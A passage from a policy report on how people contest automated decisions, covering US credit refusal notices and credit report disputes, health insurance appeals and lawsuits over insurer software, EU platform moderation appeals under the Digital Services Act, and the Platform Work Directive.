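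The reasons must be specific and must be the main ones, so a lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach its qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, even if a factor such as "age of automobile" seems to have little to do with repaying a loan. The rule sets no fixed number of reasons, though the bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

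The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a notice when a lender, employer, landlord or insurer acts against someone because of a report from a credit bureau or similar agency. According to Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice* (2026), the notice should name the agency, state that the agency did not make the decision, and explain how to dispute the report and get a free copy, which the person can request within 60 days. A lender that used a credit score must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors don't replace the reasons for the refusal, because the score may have been only part of the assessment.

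An applicant's rights depend partly on where the lender got its data. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a rental history. If a reporting agency supplied it, the applicant can dispute it with the agency. If she supplied it herself, she still gets the lender's reasons for the denial, but she has no agency file to correct.

### One notice, worked through

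In an invented example, Marta Ruiz asks a bank to lend her $7,000. The bank adds up points for five factors and approves anyone who reaches 200. Regulation B lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons they report for denying credit. One method in its commentary compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, then reports the factors where the applicant fell furthest short.

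| Factor | Marta's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record on other debts | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Type of employment | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| Length of credit history | 33 | 38 | 5 |
| Card balances compared with limits | 36 | 40 | 4 |
| Income | 52 | 39 | None |
| Total | 159 | 202 | |

The bank can take its wording from the sample forms in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix C to Part 1002*. Marta's letter would list delinquent credit obligations with others, temporary or irregular employment, and limited credit experience. The sample checklist has no entry for card balances, so the bank would have to add that reason itself. The letter doesn't include her points or the pass mark, so Marta can't tell that her payment record lowered her score seven times as much as her short credit history, or that the "delinquent obligations" are one phone bill.

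She can dispute the phone bill once she has ordered her credit report and found the bill on it. If the agency deletes the bill, her points for payment record rise from 20 to 65, which brings her total to 204, and she passes.

The bank accurately described the job information it considered, but it had not seen the permanent contract she signed three weeks earlier. The contract isn't in her credit file, so the agency has nothing to correct. She can send it to the bank, and many lenders reconsider applications, but federal law doesn't require them to.

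Marta might also think that 45 points is far too heavy a penalty for one phone bill, but she has no procedure for challenging it. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* covers "the completeness or accuracy of any item of information" in her file, which contains neither the weights in the bank's model nor the pass mark. She also can't use a dispute to argue that another, equally accurate model would have approved her.

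### How a dispute runs

The agency must investigate free of charge within 30 days, or up to 45 if Marta sends relevant information during that time (U.S. Code, 2017). It passes the dispute to the phone company, which supplied the item and must also investigate and report back. The agency must correct or delete an item that is wrong or that it can't verify. If it sides with the phone company, Marta can add a short statement to her file, complain to a regulator or sue.

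She should dispute through the agency, because federal law lets her sue the phone company over a careless investigation only if an agency forwarded the dispute to it.

Marta could wait 105 days for a corrected file if the bank takes its full 30 days, she then has to ask for the reasons, and the agency uses its extension. Even then, the bank owes her no new decision. She can ask the agency to send the correction to lenders that recently received her report, but she will probably have to apply again. The American credit system does much to help people correct their records but has almost no rules for reversing refusals.

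*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the state's new act on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027, will also apply to banks. An applicant refused credit in Colorado could then find an error, such as a stranger's phone bill, in the data the bank must show her, without first ordering a credit report.

### The bureau's circulars and what remains of them

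Regulation B dates from a time when lenders could read their own scorecards. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reports that a 2022 CFPB circular told lenders not to use complex algorithms for credit decisions if they then couldn't give specific and accurate reasons. A lender with an opaque model had to find a reliable way to extract reasons from it or stop using it for those decisions.

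CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed lenders that chose the closest reason on the sample form. The bureau wrote that if a model rejected someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop. Specific reasons matter for contesting a decision because people can't dispute a fact they don't know the lender used.

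CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a batch of 67 documents. The batch also included a circular on how agencies should investigate disputes and an advisory opinion against matching people to records by name alone, the practice that puts a stranger's phone bill in Marta's file.

Withdrawing the circulars left the written law largely unchanged, because they were statements of policy and created no duties of their own. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that trains consumer lawyers, pointed out in NCLC (2025) that the statutes, Regulation B and the official commentary had not changed, and that courts could still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive. The rule against ticking the nearest box is in the regulation's appendix, so the withdrawal did not affect it. Agencies must still use reasonable procedures to ensure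 accuracy, but a court must now decide for itself whether matching by name alone meets that standard.

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade column, reported a new circular to the same effect in May 2026. The CFPB's summary of its recent actions, in *Regulations and policy*, doesn't mention one, so lenders and applicants should rely on the regulation.

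Enforcement has changed more than the text of the rules. The CFPB (2025) told Congress that it had closed numerous investigations and dismissed or withdrawn from nearly twenty lawsuits. Applicants can sue over a missing or misleading statement of reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but most courts don't let individuals sue over the notice that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. That leaves much of the enforcement to states and other federal agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The advocacy group Better Markets complained that the OCC's AI guidance ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

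In April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that left the notices unchanged but removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Previously, a lender could be liable under Regulation B for a neutral-looking policy that put a protected group at a disadvantage without a good business reason. Applicants could use this ground to challenge a model's weights without showing that anyone meant to discriminate. It is still available for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, but not for Marta's van loan.

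The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent them. Unless the plaintiffs win, a borrower who thinks a consumer-credit model is unfair to people like her will generally need evidence that the lender intentionally treated such people differently.

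### Errors, disputes and corrections

The best evidence on credit report errors is old. In December 2012 the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress on a study of 1,001 people, a sample designed to resemble the population with credit files. Researchers reviewed nearly 3,000 credit reports with the participants and helped them dispute possible errors.

- 262 people (26%) found at least one potentially material error.
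- 206 (21% of everyone, and 79% of those who disputed) got at least one report changed.
- 129 (13%) saw a credit score change as a result.
- About 5% of everyone had an error serious enough that correcting it moved them to a better risk category, which could mean cheaper credit.

The study measured what happens when people have help, and those without it would probably find fewer errors and dispute fewer of them. The Commission also counted a change to the report as a correction, but agencies sometimes delete an accurate item because the supplier doesn't reply in time.

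A 2015 follow-up asked 121 participants about disputes they considered unresolved. About 70% still believed that at least some of the information was wrong, and half of that group planned to give up their disputes.

Other studies differ mainly in whom they asked and what they counted. In a 2011 study funded by the credit reporting industry's trade association, the Policy and Economic Research Council found that only about one report in 200 moved to a better risk category after a dispute. It counted reports, while the Commission counted people, who each have up to three reports, so the gap between their figures is smaller than it looks, though still large. At the other extreme, 34% of nearly 6,000 volunteers who checked their reports for Consumer Reports in 2021 found an error. Most of the errors were in personal details such as addresses, and people who suspect a problem are more likely to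 volunteer. The Commission's 5% seems the best single figure for errors that matter, though it is not a measurement of 2026.

Figures on the number of disputes are just as dated. The CFPB found that the three national agencies received about 8 million dispute contacts in 2011, when more than 200 million people had files. The agencies passed about 85% of the disputed items on to the companies that had supplied them, usually as a short code and often without the documents people had sent as proof. The Commission's study suggests that 21% of people with files had an error that an agency would have changed on request. Even if each contact came from a different person with such an error, about 4% of people with files disputed one that year, which is fewer than one in five of those who had one.

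Data on complaints to the bureau are more recent but harder to interpret. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. The bureau blamed the increase on credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge their files, and on social media influencers. These totals cover all financial products and count complaints, not disputes. In an earlier report, the bureau found that the three agencies reported giving relief in under 2% of covered cases in 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. That fall could reflect worse handling, more complaints without merit, or both.

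### Health insurance denials and appeals

Health insurers must report more about appeals than lenders do. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, uses federal data on plans sold through HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, or 19% of those received. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, about 0.3%. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials, but its published totals give 63%.

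These claims concern treatment that patients have already had. The figures are very different for prior authorisation, where the insurer decides before treatment. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal programme for older and disabled people, insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires prior authorisation for only a few services, and its latest comparable appeal figures are from 2022.

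| Type of denial | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Denials overturned per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 1 |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 93 |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% | 10 |
| Traditional Medicare, hospital outpatient services, 2022 | 6.6% | 22.2% | 15 |
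| Traditional Medicare, non-emergency ambulances, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% | 52 |

These figures cover all denials, whether a person or software made them. Insurers don't have to report whether software decided a claim, so nobody can calculate a separate reversal rate for automated denials from these data.

The gap between 0.3% and 11.5% is probably due in large part to how much patients stand to lose. A refusal before treatment can prevent the treatment, and the doctor who ordered it has a reason to help the patient contest the refusal. Many denials after treatment are paperwork problems between the insurer and the clinic. According to KFF, 25% of the reasons insurers gave for in-network denials were administrative, 36% fell under "other", and only 5% concerned medical necessity. A claim can still count as a denial if the clinic refiles it and the insurer then pays.

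Counting people instead of claims gives a higher figure. In KFF's 2023 survey, one in ten insured adults who had an insurance problem in the past year had filed a formal appeal. Many people don't know their rights. Only 40% believed they could take a denial to a government agency or independent medical expert, and the share was 34% among people with HealthCare.gov-style plans.

### Why a high reversal rate is not an error rate

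The four-in-five overturn rate for Medicare Advantage denials covers only denials that people appealed. People who appeal differ from those who don't, so the rate doesn't directly measure how many of the other denials were wrong.

At 2024 rates, patients appeal about 115 of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials, and reviewers find about 93 of those wrong. Nobody reviews the other 885. Assuming reviewers never make mistakes, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 97.8%, if every one was wrong. The appeals data alone can't narrow this range. For HealthCare.gov claims the range is about 0.1% to 99.8%, so we can learn almost nothing from the reversal rate about the denials that nobody appealed.

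A better estimate of how many denials are wrong requires examining a random sample of them, as the inspector general of the US health department did for a 2022 report. Its reviewers examined 250 prior authorisation denials issued by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers in the first week of June 2019. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them.

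Patients appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and won more than eight in ten of those appeals. Per 1,000 denials, that is 75 appeals and a little over 60 reversals. By the inspector general's standard, 130 of the 1,000 denials were wrong. If all the reversals came from those 130, about 70 of the 925 denials that nobody appealed were wrong, or roughly 8%. If none did, the share could be as high as 14%. Both figures are far below the 80% reversal rate on appeal, but with millions of denials a year, even 8% means that a great many patients who should have had care did not appeal.

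A reversal can also happen when the initial decision wasn't a mistake. KFF points out that a request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied only on appeal. The insurer was then right to refuse given the information it had, as Marta's bank was about her employment.

In traditional Medicare, patients and suppliers appealed 1.5% of equipment denials and won 63.9% of those appeals, while they appealed 19.6% of ambulance denials and won 26.3%. When few people appeal, they may be the ones with the strongest cases, which could explain the difference in success rates. But the services differ in other ways too, and the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest share of denials appealed (1.6%) and the lowest share of appeals that succeeded (51.0%).

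Selection can also work against people who challenge a decision. When firms file credit complaints in bulk, they mix weak cases with strong ones, which lowers the success rate. A low rate then doesn't show that credit files are accurate.

### Lawsuits over software in insurance denials

Patients have sued insurers over denials that they say software effectively decided. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the company used the tool's predictions to override doctors and cut off payment. UnitedHealth replied that staff use the tool only as a guide and that it does not make coverage decisions. Patients brought a similar case against Humana the following month.

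The UnitedHealth complaint alleged that patients win more than 90% of appeals and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and it treated the 90% as the tool's error rate. The inspector general's sample shows why that doesn't follow. Both numbers give much better support to the families' other argument, because if so few policyholders appeal, an insurer saves money on nearly every wrong denial, and losing almost all its appeals costs it little.

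In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrode them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. Those claims were based on documents in which UnitedHealth had told members that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The families could therefore argue for a human decision without relying on a statutory right to one. A ruling on those claims would settle what UnitedHealth promised its members, and would help patients less if their insurer made no such promise.

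A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its review process. Automation may have contributed to the rise, but other things also changed in those years, including the pandemic.

The dispute over Cigna is about whether doctors really reviewed the claims they denied. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the company's software flagged claims where the test was not listed as a match for the diagnosis, and that doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna answered that the system speeds up payment and runs after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. Patients sued in California in July 2023. In Europe, the Amsterdam court in the Uber case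 looked for more than symbolic human involvement, and a 1.2-second review would very likely have fallen short.

Lawmakers have begun to respond with rules that apply without patients having to invoke them. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision that denies care as medically unnecessary. Federal rules let Medicare Advantage insurers use algorithms but require them to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The federal government itself began using AI in prior authorisation in January 2026, in a trial covering selected services in six states.

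### Where protection is lost

In the simple model, 4.5% of 120 wrongly refused people appealed and half of those won, so appeals rescued 2.7 people. At Medicare Advantage's measured rates for 2024, appeals would rescue about 11 of the 120. At HealthCare.gov's measured rates, they would rescue about 0.1, fewer than the 1.2 wrong refusals that opting out prevented in the model. These estimates are rough because they use rates for all denials, and wrongly refused people probably appeal more often than others who are refused. In the inspector general's terms, Medicare Advantage appeals may have corrected as many as half of the wrong denials in 2019.

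Most health insurance denials that stand were never appealed. Of 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials, patients do not appeal 885, and insurers overturn 93 and uphold 22 on appeal. Perfect reviewers could raise the number overturned from 93 to at most 115. If twice as many people appealed and only half of the new appeals succeeded, the number would rise by more than 50. On HealthCare.gov, perfect reviewers would overturn about 3 denials per 1,000.

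People drop out of credit disputes at the same early point, since the Commission's participants needed help to find and dispute their errors. Some also drop out at a later stage that the model lacks, because a successful dispute changes the credit file but the refusal stands until the person applies again or the lender agrees to reconsider. If half of those with corrected files never went back to a lender, the dispute procedure would help only half as many people as its success rate implies. I know of no study that measures how many go back.

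Medicare Advantage avoids a similar loss because an insurer that upholds its own denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. In HealthCare.gov plans, patients have to request outside review, and in 2024 they did so for about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld. KFF cites a study of four states in which outside reviewers overturned almost half of the denials that reached them.

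## Records of platform appeals

Health insurers don't have to report which claims software decided, but the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires large platforms to report on their use of software. Every six months, they must also report how many users complain and how many complaints succeed. These reports are probably the largest public record of appeals against automated decisions. Most of the decisions are minor, but suspending an account can take away the income of someone who finds customers through it. She has to contest the suspension through the same procedure as a deleted holiday photo.

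### From the first notice to the courts

Suppose Marta Ruiz finds delivery customers through Instagram, and its software suspends her account as a fake because another Marta Ruiz has an older one. Under Article 17 of the DSA, Instagram must send her a statement of reasons that gives the facts and the rule Instagram relied on, discloses any use of automated means, and explains how she can challenge the decision. A public database holds anonymised copies of these statements, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

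Under Article 20, Marta then has at least six months to complain to Instagram free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. The article doesn't specify how much of the work a person must do. People who reported somebody else's post and want it removed can also complain.

If Instagram rejects Marta's complaint, Article 21 lets her go to an out-of-court dispute body, a private organisation certified by a national regulator. Platforms pay these bodies' fees, and users pay little or nothing. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the body can't force it to do anything. She can also sue at any stage. One of the best-known dispute bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, doesn't take disputes about impersonation or hacked accounts, so she would need to find another.

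### Complaints to the platforms

Users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in the first two years of the Digital Services Act (DSA), and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tally of the platforms' official reports, found that large platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and fully or partly reversed the original decision in 39.1% of them.

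| Service | Complaints, July to December 2025 | Reversed in full or in part |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Instagram | 8.7 million | 39.9% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Facebook | 6.6 million | 30.1% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The overall reversal rate depends heavily on which platforms report their outcomes. If Google Search had disclosed its outcomes and reversed nothing, the rate would have been 28%. Online shops have the highest rates, perhaps because a seller can often fix a listing or send a missing document and have the product relisted.

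YouTube's low rate may partly reflect a large number of weak complaints. The DSA lets platforms temporarily stop handling complaints from people who repeatedly make manifestly unfounded ones, and YouTube did so about 1.5 million times, more than once for every five complaints it received. This saves its reviewers time, but it could also shut out people who complain often because the software often gets their posts wrong.

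To measure uptake, we need to know how many decisions people could have contested and how many they did. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives both numbers for the first half of 2025.

| Facebook decision, EU | Number | Made by software | Share appealed | Reversal rate | Reversed per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a post or comment | 23.8 million | 81% | 9.5% | 34.9% | 33 |
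| Closing an account | 108.7 million | 97% | 3.5% | 22.7% | 8 |
| Removing a Marketplace listing | 10.1 million | 52% | 1.4% | 8.2% | 1 |
| Stopping a post from earning money | 0.9 million | 100% | 5.9% | 36.5% | 21 |
| Stopping a creator or publisher from earning money | 0.1 million | 100% | 4.7% | 17.0% | 8 |

These shares are approximate because some complaints concern decisions from earlier periods. Most of the closed accounts were probably fakes whose makers had no reason to complain, so the 3.5% understates how often real people complained. Even so, appeals corrected a smaller share of post removals than of Medicare Advantage denials, where patients get about 93 of every 1,000 denials reversed.

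Facebook was much quicker than an insurer. Across Facebook and Instagram, Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint.

Platforms have since automated more of their moderation and cut the number of moderators. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. According to Drecksler (2026), Meta cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 to about 5,900 in 2026 and intends to shift the work to AI.

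### What the figures hide

Platforms don't agree on what to count. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with the statements of reasons they sent to the public database. The two should match, but Snapchat sent about 2.4 million statements and reported about 19.8 million actions. Its 130,767 complaints therefore give an uptake of about 5% of the statements or 0.7% of the reported actions.

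Reported outcomes also depend on which appeals are counted. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, received 161 appeals from people whose reports it had turned down. Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists two as rejected, none as approved, and 159 as "invalid", so excluding invalid appeals leaves a sample of two.

Complaint totals also change when platforms change their policies. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science cites a study by Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. A fall in complaints after such a change wouldn't mean that the remaining decisions were better.

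The label for automated decisions is unreliable too. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their own reports but marked none of their statements in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, though it had acted on the same day that people posted the content. If users receive the same labels, many will believe that a person has already considered their post and will have less reason to ask for human review.

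A reversal doesn't show that a person reviewed the complaint. After 41,393 complaints, Facebook restored 38,730 items it had removed for cybersecurity reasons. That 94% rate seems more likely to come from correcting a faulty rule or a wrongly blocked link than from tens of thousands of separate judgements. Meta reports that people review every non-duplicate notice of illegal content, but its complaint tables don't count human reviews.

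TikTok had enough moderators for the EU in the second half of 2025 to briefly review every complaint, but it would have needed far more to have a person make every original decision. It had about 3,670 moderators, who would have worked 3.7 million hours in total if each worked 125 eight-hour days. Spending two minutes on each of the 15.4 million complaints would take 0.5 million hours, or 14% of that total. Spending two minutes on each of the 259 million removals and other measures that TikTok reported taking on its own initiative would take 8.6 million hours, more than twice the total.

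Most people never appeal, and platforms tend to count unappealed decisions as correct. Social Media Today reported that TikTok described 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 as "confirmed as correct", while it reversed 46.2% of the decisions that users complained about. Both figures can be true because the reversals, about 7.1 million, were only 2.8% of the actions TikTok reported. But if TikTok treats a decision as correct unless somebody overturns it, the 97.6% includes every wrongly removed video whose owner did not appeal.

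Meta measures accuracy in a similar way, by the share of automated actions that it later undoes, though it admits that "not all errors are restored". The share was 4.1% across Facebook and Instagram. For ordinary Facebook content, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English and 20.6% in Spanish. The software may be worse for some languages, or some users may complain more readily. If Marta posts in Spanish, she can learn little about her own chances from a single figure for the whole service.

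### Out-of-court dispute bodies

Users rarely take a rejected complaint further. In the second half of 2025, they brought 14,989 disputes to out-of-court bodies, about one for every 1,800 complaints that platforms rejected. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that 85.5% of the decided disputes went against the platform, and suggests this might be because the disputes that reach these bodies are stronger cases or because platforms are lenient when reviewing their own decisions.

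Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts 10,285 decisions in the twelve months to March 2026, of which 88% favoured the user. Defaults probably account for much of that figure, since they made up 72% of all decisions. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user without having seen it. Where its reviewers did see the content, they disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases.

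| Dispute | Eligible cases, April 2025 to March 2026 | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overruled in those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Post left up after a report | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

People whose accounts are suspended have the most to lose and are the least likely to get a real review. The Centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, but platforms often reply that they can't find it or send something else, such as the user's profile text. The 35% is also hard to interpret, because the platforms control which cases the reviewers see. Platforms may mostly supply evidence in cases they expect to win, in which case reviewers would overrule a larger share of the other suspensions if they could see them.

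Dawn reported that YouTube supplied no content during the Centre's first reporting period, so the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. The two sides have since agreed on how to share data, and YouTube has begun to send content.

Winning a case often changes little. TikTok restored a Romanian user's post and removed the penalty, and Facebook restored a Czech photographer's picture three months after he or she complained to the Centre. But the Centre doesn't consistently learn what platforms do with its decisions. Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 cases over alleged hate speech. The Centre overruled the platform in 68% of them, but knows of only a handful in which the platform complied. A default decision probably has even less effect, because it gives the platform no reason to think its original decision was wrong.

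The Centre took an average of 65 days to decide, and a suspended seller has no shop while waiting. Many people don't know that they can go to a dispute body, even though platforms must tell them. Pinterest users brought only eight eligible disputes in about seven months, and the Centre has asked Pinterest to tell users about the option more clearly.

The Centre's funding could raise concerns that it is biased towards platforms or towards users. The Centre started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, and now depends on fees that platforms pay for each case, RTÉ reported. Because users choose the dispute body, one that ruled for them more often might attract more cases and fees. The Centre's results don't suggest that it simply favours users, since it upheld about two thirds of the account suspensions it could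 examine.

### The Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, to hear appeals from users who have completed Meta's own appeals procedure. The Board chooses which cases to take. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and published just over 50 decisions, or roughly one for every 8,000 appeals.

The Oversight Board does more through the rules it persuades Meta to change than through its decisions on individual posts. Meta has committed to carry out those decisions and must answer the Board's wider recommendations. It had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The Board did not take up Meta's approach to disabling accounts until the second half of that year. It also hears appeals from people who want a post removed. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) describes a case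 the Board selected, in which Meta had left a sexualised AI video impersonating a woman on Instagram.

### Court challenges

According to the European Commission, platforms based 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own terms rather than on reports of illegal content. A complaint is therefore usually about whether the platform applied its own rule properly, though a court can also consider whether the rule is fair.

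In 2021, before the EU's Digital Services Act, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook could not rely on its hate speech terms to remove posts and block accounts, because the terms didn't promise users a hearing. Facebook had to tell users about a removal at least afterwards, warn them before blocking an account, give reasons, let them reply and then decide again.

In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, against X. The platform had made his account harder to find after its software misjudged one of his posts, and had not given him proper reasons. The court also treated the restriction as a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, partly because he used the account for his work. His damages were less than two euros, which gives other users little financial reason to sue.

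Regulators can address flaws that one lawsuit wouldn't. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's mechanism for challenging moderation decisions broke the DSA, as the law firm Slaughter and May reported. One objection was that users could not explain their appeal or attach evidence. If Marta could appeal only by pressing a button, she could not send the business registration that proves who she is, and the reviewer would have the same information that led the software to its mistake.

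American courts have offered platform users much less. Stewart blames Section 230 for the failure of all six platform cases in his collection and treats them as proof that even full evidence about an algorithm is useless where the law grants immunity.

The six cases reveal little about whether better evidence would help a suspended user. None of the claimants sought to restore a post or an account. They blamed platforms for harm that other users had caused, including terrorist attacks and harassment, and the cases show that such claims are hard to win in the United States. Courts dismissed the cases at an early stage, before the claimants could demand internal documents, so it is doubtful that anyone had full access to the algorithms. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court ruled that the platforms had not aided the terrorist attack in question, and it then sent back *Gonzalez v. Google*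 without ruling on Section 230.

Stewart criticizes ordinary platform appeals because users learn which guideline they supposedly broke but can't find out what triggered the software or whether different wording would have passed. He would give users limited rights to test the software, or access through a representative, with a delay of 48 to 72 hours to stop spammers from using the tests to evade live moderation.

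### Leaving the platform

The DSA doesn't let users opt out of automated moderation and have a person judge their posts instead. It does require the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is investigating whether Meta makes that feed hard to choose (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). Users who choose that feed change only what they see, and their own posts are still subject to automated moderation.

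A user who objects to automated moderation can therefore only leave. Hirschman calls this exit, but leaving does not lead to a person making any decision. If Marta moved from Instagram to TikTok, software would still make nearly all the removals. She would also lose the followers who book her deliveries, whereas someone who only looks at friends' photos would lose much less.

Leaving a platform doesn't help someone whose account it has already closed. According to Meta, people whose Facebook accounts it has terminated can't use any Facebook service while they appeal. Only an appeal can restore the income from a closed account.

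Few creators appeal when a platform stops them from earning money. Facebook's software imposed this restriction on 124,105 publishers and creators in the first half of 2025. Of these, 5,781 complained, and 985 got the restriction lifted. Some restrictions are hard to dispute because they rest on simple facts, such as living in an ineligible country. Others may depend on earlier removals of posts, and in those cases a creator would do better to contest the removal first.

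### When the platform assigns the work

Drivers and couriers depend on platforms even more directly, because the software that rates them also assigns their work. US courts have mostly not ruled on the merits of their complaints. Stewart lists three cases in which Uber or Lyft drivers challenged the loss of their accounts and lost because they had agreed to private arbitration. None of the drivers had obtained evidence about the system. In Amsterdam, drivers won at least in part when they used Article 22 of the GDPR against Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola.

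The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, goes well beyond the DSA for people in this position. It covers people who work through digital labour platforms, including the self-employed, and combines a categorical exclusion with a right to contest:

- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm.
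- The platform must give written reasons for such a decision by the day it takes effect at the latest, and for a refusal to pay.
- The worker can ask for a review and must get a precise written answer within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, if it can't, pay compensation.

If the mix-up over missed deliveries happened on an app in Madrid, a manager would have to decide whether to end Marta's contract, even if she had never asked for that. She would learn the reason in time to dispute it, and the two-week limit is much shorter than the 45 to 90 days California allows. But she would still need to see the faulty record to explain the mistake.

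The directive tries to prevent token review by protecting the reviewers. Platforms must employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Otherwise, a manager who feared for her job would have good reason to leave the software's decisions in place. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated systems affect workers.

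Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there are no records yet of how many workers use the review or how often they succeed. A YouTuber whose income depends on her channel probably gets none of these rights, because the directive covers work that someone does at a customer's request. She has to rely on the DSA's procedure, under which software can still close her channel before a person reviews it.

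## Administrative law and failures of automated government decisions

A courier can leave an app that treats her badly, but if her government stops her unemployment benefit, she can't claim it elsewhere. She can't choose a different tax office either. Leaving is therefore almost useless against the state. An agency could let people opt out of the software by passing their files to an official, but agencies often automate so that fewer officials have to read files, and few offer this choice.

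German income tax is an exception. The tax return has a section where taxpayers can ask for an official to handle it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, list this request as one of three things that stop a fully automated assessment, along with random checks and warnings from the tax office's risk software. Taxpayers make the request when they file, when they usually know whether their year was unusual. The request does not help people who don't know that the office holds wrong data about them.

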